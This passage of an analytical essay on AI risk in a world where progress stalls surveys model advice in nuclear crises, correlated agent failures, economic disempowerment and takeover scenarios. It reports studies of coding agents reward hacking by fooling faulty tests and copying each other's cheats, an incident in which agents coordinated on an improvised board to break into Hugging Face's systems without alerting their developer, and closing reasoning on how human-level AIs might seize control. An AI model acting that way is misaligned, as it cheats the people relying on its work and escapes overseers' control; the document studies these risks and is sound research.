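Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the training data. Strategists have written much more about threats and resolve than about how to accept defeat, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. Panda and Reddie also argue that games between models are evidence about models and provide little evidence about how human leaders would behave. That is a good reason not to use the games to predict today's wars, but the behaviour of models is what matters if agents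 take over some of the decisions.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that they intend to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons in human hands. AI models could still influence a crisis through their advice. Jensen and colleagues asked eight models to choose what a state should do in 151 scenarios written by experts, and collected about 380,000 answers. When asked how far to escalate, each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers and making nuclear threats in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

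Jensen and colleagues asked for a single decision, while Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, which may partly explain why their result looks much milder than his. The highest rate of nuclear use they found for any model was 1.9%. If a model had an independent 1.9% chance of using nuclear weapons at each decision, it would use them in about 26% of crises with 16 decisions. If both sides were run by such models, at least one would use them in about 46%. Real decisions aren't independent, and an opponent's threats could push the rate up or down, but the calculation still suggests that a small risk in each decision can become a large one over a long crisis.

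The advice was also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues put every question to each model five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or attack in some answers and neither in others. An official who asked only once wouldn't know that asking again might produce very different advice. Models also chose a nuclear option more often when advising North Korea (31% of the time) than when advising the United States (10%), though some of that gap may reflect real differences in policy.

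Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. An earlier study, *Human vs. Machine*, compared language models with 107 national security experts in a fictional US-China crisis. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, though the study used older models.

Multiple-choice questions can also make models seem less willing to compromise than they are. On arms control, Jensen and colleagues let models choose only between cooperating and refusing, and two of the models refused about 70% of the time. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of these questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and in all 14 they proposed cooperating on certain conditions. A diplomat who asks a model a yes-or-no question may therefore get a refusal even when the model would have proposed a deal in response to an open question.

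## How failures coincide and spread

In a correlated failure, a shared cause makes many systems fail at once, even if they never interact. Agents that work side by side can also copy each other's bad habits, and a fault in one system can disrupt another that is working as its owner intended.

### Many copies, one mistake

Suppose 1,000 pharmacies each use an agent to reorder medicine, and each agent has a 1% chance of getting the day's order badly wrong. On average, ten agents fail per day. How far the number strays from ten depends on whether they fail independently. If n agents each fail with probability p, and the failures of any two agents have correlation c, the variance of the number of failures is

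np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)c]

The square root of this is the standard deviation, a typical distance from the average. If the agents fail independently, c is 0 and the standard deviation is about 3, so almost every day has between 3 and 19 failures. If c is 0.1, the average is still ten, but the standard deviation is about 32.

For example, something such as an unfamiliar abbreviation in a supplier's notice might confuse the base model on one day in eleven. About 109 agents would fail on that day and none on the other ten. If the supplier's staff can correct 30 bad orders a day by hand, independent failures would almost never cause a shortage, but correlated failures would leave about 80 pharmacies without the right medicine each time.

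When failures are correlated, adding more agents barely reduces the relative variation in how many fail. With a million agents and an average of 10,000 failures, the standard deviation is about 100 if they fail independently and about 31,000 if the correlation c is 0.1. Relative to the average, the number of failures among a thousand agents with a correlation of 0.1 is as unpredictable as it is among ten independent ones. An insurer that covered all thousand correlated agents would have far less protection than its number of customers suggests.

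### Shared errors across models

Nobody has measured c for agents at work across the economy, but researchers have measured how often different models make the same mistake. On a question with three wrong options, two models that are both wrong would choose the same option a third of the time by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agreed substantially more often than chance. Two closely related Llama models agreed 97% of the time. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer or with the same architecture, and also between more accurate models. If followers catch up with the leaders during a stall, their models may therefore make more of the same mistakes.

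Some of these shared errors come from faulty tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) compared 37 models on more than 12,000 questions. On seven questions, at least 36 models chose the same answer and were marked wrong, but for six of those questions the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Such cases were too rare to explain the wider pattern of shared errors.

Shared errors matter most when one model checks another's work, because the checker is useful only if it catches what the first model missed. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. If the models separately accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share they both accept is

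p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Using simple classifiers that read models' internal activity, Gorbett and colleagues measured average error correlations of 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. If two models each accept 10% of false claims, 1% of false claims would get past both if their errors were independent, 3.3% if the correlation were 0.26, and 4.2% if it were 0.36. Choosing a checker from another family therefore helps a little. But if the new checker accepts 15% of false claims instead of 10%, the share that gets past both rises to 4.3%, slightly more than with a checker from the same family.

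Their results for 15 open-weight models were similar. Two models from the same family both accepted a false claim 9.8% of the time, compared with 8.9% for two models from different families. With another type of classifier, pairs from different families did slightly worse. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of models matters much more than whether they share a family. Gorbett and colleagues also cite a finding that nine frontier models acting as judges provided only about as much information as two independent votes. By the variance formula, that would mean a correlation of about 0.44.

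### The same choice at the same moment

A choice that is harmless when one agent makes it can be harmful when they all do. In the research that included the three-agent fight over a Python program, Anthropic found that copies of a model often made identical choices even when they had countless options. When 30 agents came online at the same time to build a game, 18 named their own branch of the code "mvp-game-loop". When Anthropic told another group to create something impressive, over half built one of two kinds of program and ran into similar problems, even though they could have talked to each other first.

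Many agents making the same demand can overwhelm a shared system. Anthropic asked agents to get jobs accepted by a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents quickly set up programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117, or about one in 20,000.

Each agent has reason to ask more often, since one that waits may lose its place. A more capable agent might ask even faster. Computer networks have long handled a similar problem by making each device wait a random time before trying again. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents could agree on such rules, though whether agents would follow them depends on their instructions and the model.

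### How behaviour spreads by imitation

Imitation can make agents behave alike even if they started differently. Let R be the average number of agents that each affected agent converts. If R is 0.8, one affected agent leads to about five in total, including itself, and then the behaviour dies out. If R is 1.2, there are about six new cases in the tenth round and 237 in the thirtieth, and the behaviour keeps spreading until few unaffected agents are left.

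Agents can imitate each other even when they have no reason to. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents saw everyone else's choice between two meaningless options and then chose again. Most models drifted towards the majority until the whole group agreed. Llama 3 70B agents could reach agreement in groups of about 30, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents still did so in groups of 1,000, the largest size tested. But these were older models with no memory of earlier rounds and nothing at stake that would give them a reason to resist the majority.

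In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code to fool the test and told agents to report tasks they couldn't complete. Most of the 17 experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the automatic checker had accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

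Rejecting the cheats only partly stopped them from spreading. When Vaid had an AI reviewer read the code, it approved one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the team's records cheated too. Agents can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the test. Early warnings from honest teammates worked better. With one cheater in the records, 61 of 80 agents cheated if nobody warned them, 12 cheated after one warning, and 2 cheated after two warnings. But once the checker had accepted a cheat, 82% cheated despite a warning.

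A third of team agents cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work to imitate. Vaid traced this to a sentence in their shared instructions that said code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Imitation then spread the cheating within these teams.

Vaid also planted one cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see the work of six neighbours. Cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But imitation can't explain all of this, because the first 11% amounts to about twenty agents per network, and only six could have seen the planted cheat. Vaid found separately that agents were more likely to cheat after seeing honest teammates fail. On a second problem, no agent in the networks cheated.

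Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, estimated R directly. They trained small models until they cheated on coding tests, then showed their work to other models as examples. Each model's successful programs became the examples for a fresh copy of the same model, and so on down a chain. While cheating is still rare,

R = kθ / u

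Here k is the number of examples an agent sees, θ is the chance that it cheats after seeing exactly one cheat among them, and u is the chance that it passes honestly when it sees none. Suppose an agent sees five examples and θ is 8%. If agents pass 80% of tasks honestly, R is 0.5 and the cheating dies out. If they pass only 20% honestly, R is 2 and the cheating spreads, because there are fewer honest solutions to crowd out the cheats.

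When the cheats included comments justifying them, the estimated R for Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard tasks was 3.40 (95% interval 1.44 to 6.34). Without the comments, it was below 1. It was also below 1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the full set of tasks and for Gemini 3.5 Flash on both sets. The comments became more common and more persuasive as the code passed down the chain. Cheating declined when Hu and colleagues added enough honest solutions to bring the predicted R down to 1 or lower.

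Cheating can therefore sustain itself, but only under some conditions. Hard tasks make cheating more likely, and a stall in AI progress would leave many tasks beyond the models' ability for years. Customers could reduce the danger by no longer assigning those tasks, or by rewarding agents for admitting they can't do them.

Ideas seem to spread less easily than shortcuts. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) bred messages designed to make agents adopt a belief and pass it on. Some messages worked, including one that promoted AI supremacy, but harmful ones spread less well than harmless ones. A brief warning in an agent's instructions made it almost immune. Shortcuts probably spread more easily partly because they help an agent finish its task, while a new belief usually distracts it.

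### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were taking a test of hacking ability when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents responsible were copies of one unreleased model. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. Basu (2026), in *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*, reports that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents found one another through an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack to look for the answers to the test.

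Some of the agents clearly influenced each other. One recognised that the attack was outside its task but continued, partly because of "peers doing it". Another hesitated until a peer posted "GO", which it took as authorisation. Others refused to take part, but investigators found none that alerted OpenAI.

It is less clear how much of the incident was due to imitation. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Many agents therefore had the same reason to look for a way to cheat before they had any contact with each other. Anderson points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that agents probably wouldn't have found the board unless they were already exploring how to cheat. The agents that found it may therefore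 have been unusually easy to persuade.

The evidence is also incomplete. The outside investigators had six days, studied only a small part of the episode, and relied on AI agents that sometimes missed evidence or made mistakes. OpenAI had also run the test with weaker safeguards than its products have. In a later test, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI used ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. This result is reassuring about ChatGPT, but less so about open-weight models.

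The problem extends beyond OpenAI. Anderson cites a report from Britain's AI Security Institute that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs.

### Trusting too much and too little

Agents that are less willing to follow each other might avoid some of these failures, but groups also need their members to listen to each other. In one Anthropic experiment, an agent used reports from four scouts to make choices, such as which of two routes to take. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and the agent could catch it by comparing reports. When that rate was set higher, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while Sonnet models fell to about 62%.

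In another experiment, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, but the facts that only one agent knew were enough to show that the other was better. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents were right about 85% of the time, but groups of the other models were right only 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than chance. Groups of people make the same mistake when they keep discussing what everybody already knows.

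Making agents more suspicious would help against the lying scout but could make the groups do worse, because an agent that has the decisive fact looks much like one that made it up. Agents need a way to tell the two apart, such as a record of which agents have been right before.

### Shocks that travel through linked systems

A failure can also spread between systems that share no model and don't copy each other. It is enough for one system to react to what another does. The best-documented example is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. The programs responsible were far simpler than today's agents. The joint report of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the two American regulators involved, gives this timeline in New York time:

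| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | An investment company starts a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency traders, which have been buying some of the contracts, begin to sell them. The price falls about 3%. |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade more than 27,000 contracts, mostly passing them back and forth. Together they add only about 200 to their holdings. |
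| 2:45:28 | The futures exchange automatically pauses trading in the contract for five seconds. The price then steadies and starts to recover. |
| 2:40–3:00 | More than 20,000 trades in individual securities take place at prices over 60% away from their earlier values, some at a penny or less. |
| About 3:00 | Most prices are back near reasonable levels. |

The selling program was set to make up 9% of recent trading volume, whatever the price. Fast traders passing contracts back and forth raised the volume, so the program sold faster. It finished in about 20 minutes, while a similar sale earlier that year had taken more than five hours. Other firms bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which carried the fall into the stock market. There, many trading programs shut off because prices were moving so fast. Some of the remaining sell orders were then filled at a penny by placeholder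 bids that nobody had expected to use.

Reactions like these can turn a small shock into a large one. In a simple model, every 1% fall in price causes automatic selling that lowers the price by another g%. An initial fall of 1% then grows to 1/(1 − g)%, which is 2% if g is 0.5 and 10% if g is 0.9. If g is 1 or more, the fall continues until something interrupts it, as the five-second pause did in the futures market in 2010.

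People still dispute what started the crash. The futures exchange objected that the big sale was only a small part of the day's trading, and American prosecutors later said that fake orders from a trader in London had contributed. But the reactions that followed could also have amplified a different initial shock.

AI agents might behave better, since a capable agent would know that a large company's shares are worth more than a penny and might buy them. But it might also expect everyone else to sell and try to sell before they do. Outside finance, there is often no equivalent of an exchange that can pause all activity. If delivery agents all reroute around one closed port and overwhelm the next, there may be nobody with the authority to stop them.

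### How much diversity helps

Most of these experiments used copies of one model in nearly identical situations, which makes failures more likely to coincide. Anthropic expects deployed agents to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude. Some evidence suggests that different histories make failures less likely to coincide. In Vaid's experiments, agents that had seen a cheat accepted often cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, but most of the effect disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Different histories won't help much, though, when all the agents encounter the same trigger, such as the supplier's notice that confuses the pharmacies' agents.

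The results for mixed pairs of models suggest that using models from different makers does little to reduce shared errors. It could do more to limit imitation, because models differ greatly in how readily they copy. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where Vaid showed it an accepted cheat. If a share v of agents never copies, R falls to R(1 − v). At the highest estimate from Hu and colleagues, 3.40, stopping the spread would require about 71% of agents to never copy. At the lower end of that estimate's interval, 1.44, it would require about 31%.

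However, buyers can't reliably tell from a model's maker whether it is immune. Given five examples from one of the cheating models, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated 74% of the time. GPT-5.5 almost never cheated on its first attempt, but it sometimes cheated when that attempt failed and it could try again. A buyer would have to test each version in conditions like those of the actual job.

In linked systems, how differently agents react matters more than whether they come from different makers. In the 2010 crash, trading firms used programs they had written themselves, but too many of those programs sold or shut down when prices fell quickly. A few large buyers with standing orders to buy at much lower prices could have slowed the crash. Different reactions can also cause trouble, as with the two models that blocked an ambulance because each had learned a different country's rule.

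A few companies supply most base models, so buyers can't get much variety, and they have little reason to seek it. A pharmacy that switches to a less common model bears all the harm if the new agent is slightly worse. Much of the benefit goes to other pharmacies, because the supplier's staff have one fewer bad order to correct when the popular model fails.

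## How competition could erode human influence

Competition alone could cause gradual disempowerment, without a revolt or a faulty AI system. The argument starts with wages, because most adults live on them and workers who are hard to replace have bargaining power.

### Wages when workers can be copied

Suppose an AI does a bookkeeper's job as well as a human for c dollars an hour. A human bookkeeper who charges more than c will eventually lose the work, since clients can always run another copy of the AI. If the AI is three times as fast, the human can charge at most c/3 an hour. A shortage of bookkeepers would normally raise their pay, but here clients would just run more copies.

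The cap can fall quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the cost of a given level of AI performance has dropped by about 47% each quarter since 2023. After a year at that pace, a cap of $20 an hour would fall to about $1.60 an hour.

Wages may rise before they fall. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, the economist Robin Hanson separates two effects of machines on pay. A bookkeeper whose AI sorts the receipts can serve more clients and earn more. Once the AI can also do the rest of the job, it competes with the bookkeeper, and wages can fall as fast as computer prices. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) sketches a similar path in which wages grow for a while and then collapse before AI has taken over every task.

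Hanson later imagined an economy whose workers are scanned human brains running as software. Because anyone can copy a good worker, competition pushes the copies' pay down to little more than the cost of running them, while biological humans live on their investments. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) compares human workers to horses. The United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 and about 2 million by the early 1950s, as cars and tractors took over their work. Unlike horses, people can own the machines that replace them, so humanity as a whole could become very rich. But anyone who owned nothing would depend on other people's generosity or on the state.

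### Why having a job may not be enough

A common reply is that people will always have work, however good AI becomes. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2026), the economist Noah Smith gives the example of an AI that produces $1,000 of value an hour as a doctor, or $2,000 as an engineer using the same computing power. A human doctor produces $200 an hour. The AI is the better doctor, but society gets more value if it does engineering while the human treats patients. Economists call this comparative advantage, and everyone has one in some kind of work.

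People can have a comparative advantage in a job and still earn too little from it to live on. Suppose a human doctor is as good as an AI doctor but five times slower. If the computing power needed to run the AI rents for $2,000 an hour, the human can charge up to $400 an hour. If so many data centres open that the rent falls to $20, the human can charge only $4, despite still having a comparative advantage in medicine.

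Smith expects the rent to stay high because a richer society would keep finding valuable uses for AI. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a partly similar result with a model in which AI can do all work and computing power grows without limit. Wages settle at the value of the computing power needed to replace the worker, and on average they are higher than before. But they stop growing while the economy keeps growing with its computing power, so workers' share of income tends towards zero.

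Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs at least 10^16 operations a second and that all the world's computers together perform 10^21. By those estimates, eight billion brains do about 80,000 times as much computation as the world's computers. If computing power grew 3.3-fold a year, roughly the recent pace for AI chips, computers would need more than nine years to catch up. The estimate for computers is a few years old, so the gap is probably smaller now.

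Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025) describes how wages could fall instead. In a standard model of the economy, the wage is

wage = a × A × L^(a−1) × K^b

Here L is the amount of labour, human or AI, K is capital such as factories and railways, and A is the level of technology. The exponents a and b measure how much labour and capital contribute to output. If a is 0.6 and AI multiplies the labour supply by ten while nothing else changes, the wage falls by about 60%. If capital also grows tenfold, but land is scarce and b is only 0.3, the wage still falls by about 21%. Technology would have to improve by about 26% to offset that remaining fall.

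Before the Industrial Revolution, population growth kept outrunning technology in this way, and most people lived close to subsistence. But wages couldn't stay below what workers needed to survive. AI workers need only hardware and energy, so competition with them could push human wages below the cost of food. Matthew Barnett, who wrote the Epoch AI essay, guessed there was a one in three chance of this within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100. These odds are for AI that can replace people in all work, including physical work, and AI can count as human-level without being able to do that.

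Smith and Barnett disagree mainly about what will be scarce. If chips remain hard to make, computing power stays expensive and people can earn good wages doing work that computing power is too valuable to be used for. If chips become plentiful while energy and land are scarce, data centre operators could outbid people for both. Smith accepts that this could happen and favours laws to stop AI from using too much of the energy and land that people need.

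A stall in AI progress would have mixed effects on wages. Barnett expects technological progress to keep wages up for some time, so slower progress would be bad for workers if the number of AI copies kept growing. But copies of a human-level AI could still invent better batteries or crops after the models had stopped improving. A stall would also leave some tasks that AI can't do, and people who do those tasks could earn more as everything else gets cheaper.

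### What the labour market shows so far

If AI were replacing people on a large scale, workers' share of national income should be falling. Kulveit and colleagues note that this share stayed at around 60% in the United States for over a century, even as electricity and computers took over many kinds of work. Their paper came out in January 2025, before agents were widely used, so the figure is evidence about earlier machines rather than AI.

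Any change since then is probably small. The typical American company spends about $12 per employee a month on AI, which is too little to have replaced many people unless its staff do a lot with free or very cheap tools.

The effect on wages may also be too small to see yet. In the extreme scenario of Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, the economy in 2030 is 32% larger than it would be without AI, and wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5% lower. If the wage gap opened evenly over four years, it would widen by about 3 percentage points a year, which is hard to distinguish from normal variation in a single year's figures. In the modest scenario, the differences are small even in 2030. Wages outside cognitive work grow faster in every scenario than they would without AI, so AI could replace people without average pay falling.

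### Selection among organisations

Companies may hand over decisions as well as tasks. Imagine two kinds of supermarket chain. In one, managers approve every supplier and price. In the other, AI agents decide, and the chain grows 2% a month faster because it reacts sooner and pays fewer managers. If the automated chains start with 1% of the market, the ratio between the two kinds is 1 to 99, and it grows by 2% a month. The time until they are equal is

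ln 99 / ln 1.02 ≈ 232 months

The automated chains would take about 19 years to reach half the market. After ten years, they would still have only about 10% of it, and shoppers might not have noticed anything. Reaching half would take about four years if the chains grew 10% a month faster than their rivals, and about 232 years if they grew 2% a year faster.

Competition could erode human influence even if no manager prefers AI, because the chains that keep human approval would lose customers and shrink. Imitation would speed this up, because a chain can copy its rival's methods before its customers leave. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Allan Dafoe, who leads frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, says that technology merely opens a door, and that military and economic competition "forces us through".

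Current rules can add to the pressure to replace workers with AI. Kulveit and colleagues point out that employers must pay social contributions and a minimum wage for human workers and meet safety standards, while few equivalent costs apply to AI. They also expect people to stop training for jobs that AI might soon do, and the resulting shortage of workers would increase the need for AI. If nobody trains as a supermarket buyer, even a chain that wants human buyers will have to use AI agents.

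The model probably exaggerates how steady the advantage would be. A lead of 2% a month compounds to 27% a year, which few companies keep up for long. Handing decisions to AI can also lose money, as it did when the vending-machine agent paid fraudulent wholesalers. A government can remove the advantage altogether by making every company bear the same cost, for example by requiring every pharmacy to have a person approve prescriptions. This is harder between countries, because a government that slows its own army or industry can't make its rivals do the same.

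### Targets that are easy to measure

Competition also rewards organisations for whatever customers, investors and officials can measure. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that machine learning will make this worse. Trial and error works well for a goal like persuading Bob to vote for Alice, but badly for helping him decide whether electing her would lead to the kind of society he wants, because nobody can measure that result quickly.

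Suppose a police force tells its AI agents to reduce complaints. Preventing a burglary costs $1,000 and making the complaint form harder to find costs $10, but each avoids one complaint. An agent that considers only the target will choose the cheaper option. If somebody notices and forbids it, the agent can look for the next cheapest trick.

Christiano expects people to fix such problems for a while, until the systems become too complicated for humans to reason about. Investors would own shares in very profitable companies, and their advisers would make them think their money was changing the world. People might never all agree that things had gone wrong, because they really would be getting richer.

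In the second half of Christiano's essay, some AI systems seek influence for its own sake and behave well in training because doing so helps them gain it. Society comes to depend on them, and a war or cyberattack then sets off so many failures at once that people can't recover. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such systems. Whether they could take control together is a separate question from the slow loss of human influence described in the first half.

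Both halves assume that developers have failed to make AI pursue what people intend. Christiano also thinks the problems are worse when progress is fast, but he is still scared of a transition that takes several years. If progress stalled, police chiefs would have more time to learn the tricks of one generation of agents. But the agents could still find new tricks by trial and error, without becoming more intelligent, for as long as they were rewarded for meeting the target.

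### Production that nobody steers

Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, puts more weight on the relations between organisations in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Critch compares some social processes to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the others keep walking and that person soon catches up. Persuading the whole group to eat somewhere else may be easier than changing one person's mind.

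Critch's main example is a story about a "production web". Companies buy software that automates management, and those that automate fastest win more business. These companies begin to trade mostly with each other. Their goods are so cheap that regulators struggle to prove that customers are being harmed, and countries with strict rules either loosen them or fall behind. Eventually board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them content. The companies end up using the farmland and drinking water that people need to survive. Critch tells several versions of the story, and the outcome is the same whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first.

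A company run by an AI loyal to its shareholders seems unlikely to let them run out of water, since the AI could warn the board and propose an agreement with other companies. However, the board might have told the AI to stop consulting it, because rivals decide in minutes and the board meets once a month. Every board might want the whole industry to slow down, but none could go first without losing ground to rivals. Such pressure could plausibly cause people to lose track of prices and contracts. It is a less convincing explanation for a disaster that builds up over years, because boards and governments would have many chances to agree on limits.

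### States that no longer need their citizens

Governments may not protect people if companies don't. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments serve citizens partly because citizens vote and partly because states need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over those roles, elections could continue while governments lose one of their main reasons to heed voters.

For example, suppose schooling costs 5% of national income, and workers would produce a fifth less without it. If human labour produces 60% of national income, closing the schools would save 5% and lose 12%. If AI has reduced labour's share to 10%, closing them would save 5% and lose only 2%. A ruler who cared only about revenue would keep the schools in the first case and close them in the second.

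The closest existing examples are "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their people. Kulveit and colleagues cite research suggesting that citizens of such states take less part in politics, and that rulers can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. The comparison is useful but inconclusive. Norway also earns a great deal from oil and remains a democracy, probably because it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. Today's democracies would be in a similar position if AI made their citizens less necessary, since they already have democratic institutions.

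Soldiers and police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that mistreats the families they come from risks a coup. Automated forces would weaken both checks. Law could also become harder for people to use. If AI drafts and interprets statutes, a tenant might need an AI to find out whether an eviction is legal.

If AI eliminates most wages, a government could tax the profits from AI and pay everyone an income. Citizens would then depend for their living on a government that no longer relied on their taxes. Companies that profit from AI would also have money to influence elections and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues think these effects could reinforce one another until people can't reverse them, and might lead to human extinction.

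In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Carvalho describes a version in which a small human elite keeps control. Once the rich no longer need workers, they have less reason to pay for public education or support a basic income. Carvalho thinks this is unlikely but would be catastrophic. The outcome for most people would resemble the one Kulveit and colleagues describe.

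### Owners, voters and advisers

Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), accepts that most people could lose influence this way but doubts that everybody would. If AI earns no wages, all the income from its work goes to its human owners. Governments could tax that income at more than 50%. People could ask truthful AI advisers what was happening to them and, because the process is slow, would have time to react. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

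There would probably be enough money for a good outcome. Suppose national income is 100, of which 60 goes to wages and 40 to owners. AI then doubles the total to 200, but wages fall to 20 and owners receive 180. A household that lives on wages loses two thirds of its income even though the economy has doubled. A 50% tax on the owners' income would raise 90, and if the government shared this equally, wages and payments would total 110. It is less certain that voters could pass such a tax, because they would have less economic power when they needed it.

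Ownership is also less secure for people who can't earn a wage, because they may be unable to recover if they lose the investments or state payments they live on. And formal authority can outlast real power, as it has for the British monarchy. But English kings lost their power through civil war and revolution, with plenty of warning. Modern voters and owners would probably resist too, if they noticed what they were losing.

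Advice from AI could help them notice. Davidson's case for this partly depends on superintelligent assistants, which a stalled world wouldn't have. Its advisers would be more like competent lawyers or economists, available to everyone at low cost. That would still help people who can't afford a lawyer today. But Davidson also says this could fail if people come to prefer AI that flatters them and plays down long-term dangers over AI that tells them the truth.

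A stall weakens another of Davidson's arguments. He doubts that AI would stay slightly misaligned for long, because millions of superintelligent systems could work on fixing the problem. Human-level systems could work on it too, but they might not be capable enough to solve it. Slightly misaligned AI might then remain in use for decades, the situation in which Davidson finds gradual disempowerment most plausible.

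### Enhanced humans and human-AI teams

Yosarian2, who first described the stalled scenario, hoped that people would become more capable while AI stood still, but human enhancement is slow. Shulman and Bostrom estimated in 2014 that choosing the best of ten embryos could raise a child's IQ by at most about 11.5 points, and the child would need about twenty years to grow up and start work. Brain-computer interfaces could help adults sooner, though so far they have mostly let paralysed people communicate or control devices.

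Enhancement raises the cap on wages but doesn't remove it. If an implant made a bookkeeper twice as productive, the most she could charge per hour would double. With AI prices falling by 47% a quarter, that gain would be gone in a little over three months. If AI progress stalled, prices might fall only as fast as chips improved. At 30% a year, the gain would last about two years. Enhancement would then have a much better chance of keeping up, but it would have to be repeated, and people who couldn't afford it would fall behind those who could.

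Teams of people and AI agents are a more immediate hope. A bookkeeper with ten agents can do better than eleven agents as long as she is better than they are at noticing that a client is lying. A stall in AI progress protects this arrangement, because the next model won't suddenly learn the missing skill. But one bookkeeper may now do what used to take several, so the others will need different work unless demand for bookkeeping grows. The bookkeeper who stays can also lose the skill that makes her useful. Carvalho warns that people may stop learning what AI does well and have fewer experts to learn from, in which case AI could overtake them without improving.

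### Time to adapt

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the usual accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI progress will be uninterrupted. The criticism matters most for the claim that AI will do almost everything better than people. If models stopped at roughly human level and remained weak at some tasks, companies and governments would still need people for those tasks, and those people would keep some bargaining power.

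The rest of the argument doesn't depend on better models. Supermarket chains could spend the 19 years of the earlier example learning to use the same agents, and the last human approvals could disappear long after the technology had stopped changing. A government would have the same 19 years to tax AI profits, spread ownership or require human approval of important decisions. It would probably do best to start early, while workers still have the power to strike and some people still know how to make the decisions without AI.

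## Whether many human-level systems could take control together

AI systems might seize control deliberately instead of gaining influence gradually. Human-level systems could succeed only if they were unusually good at the few skills that matter for gaining power, or if very many of them acted together.

### Gaining power before building better AI

Mennen compares two thresholds. An AI can start an intelligence explosion once it is sufficiently better than human researchers at building AI. It can gain a decisive strategic advantage once it is sufficiently better than humanity at getting its way in the world. It won't necessarily cross the research threshold first. Some tasks are much easier for AI than for people, and others are much harder. In 2017 AI was not good at programming AI, so Mennen thought this might be one of the hardest tasks for it. Meanwhile, an AI might spot a weakness in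 human defences that no person would think of.

Evidence since then is mixed. AI now does much of the programming in AI research, so that part of Mennen's guess looks less plausible. But agents are still poor at choosing and judging research projects, and they are very good at hacking, which is more useful for seizing power than for designing a better model.

Mennen adds that an AI able to build a smarter successor might choose not to, because it couldn't make the successor share its goals. Mennen thought this unlikely for an AI with an explicit description of its preferences. Today's models have no such description, so a misaligned model would face much the same alignment problem as its developers.

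A small edge in one crucial skill may be enough for a takeover if attacking is easier than defending. But as Sotala points out, an AI that depends on power stations run by people can't destroy those people without losing its power supply. It needs either a way to rebuild afterwards or an attack that spares what it depends on. An AI that expects people to destroy it might attack anyway, since it has less to lose.

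Vadim Kosoy, one of Sotala's readers, replied that as infrastructure becomes more automated, AI will be able to survive without people more easily and will have more to attack. In a long stall, a takeover could therefore become easier every year even if the models stayed the same.

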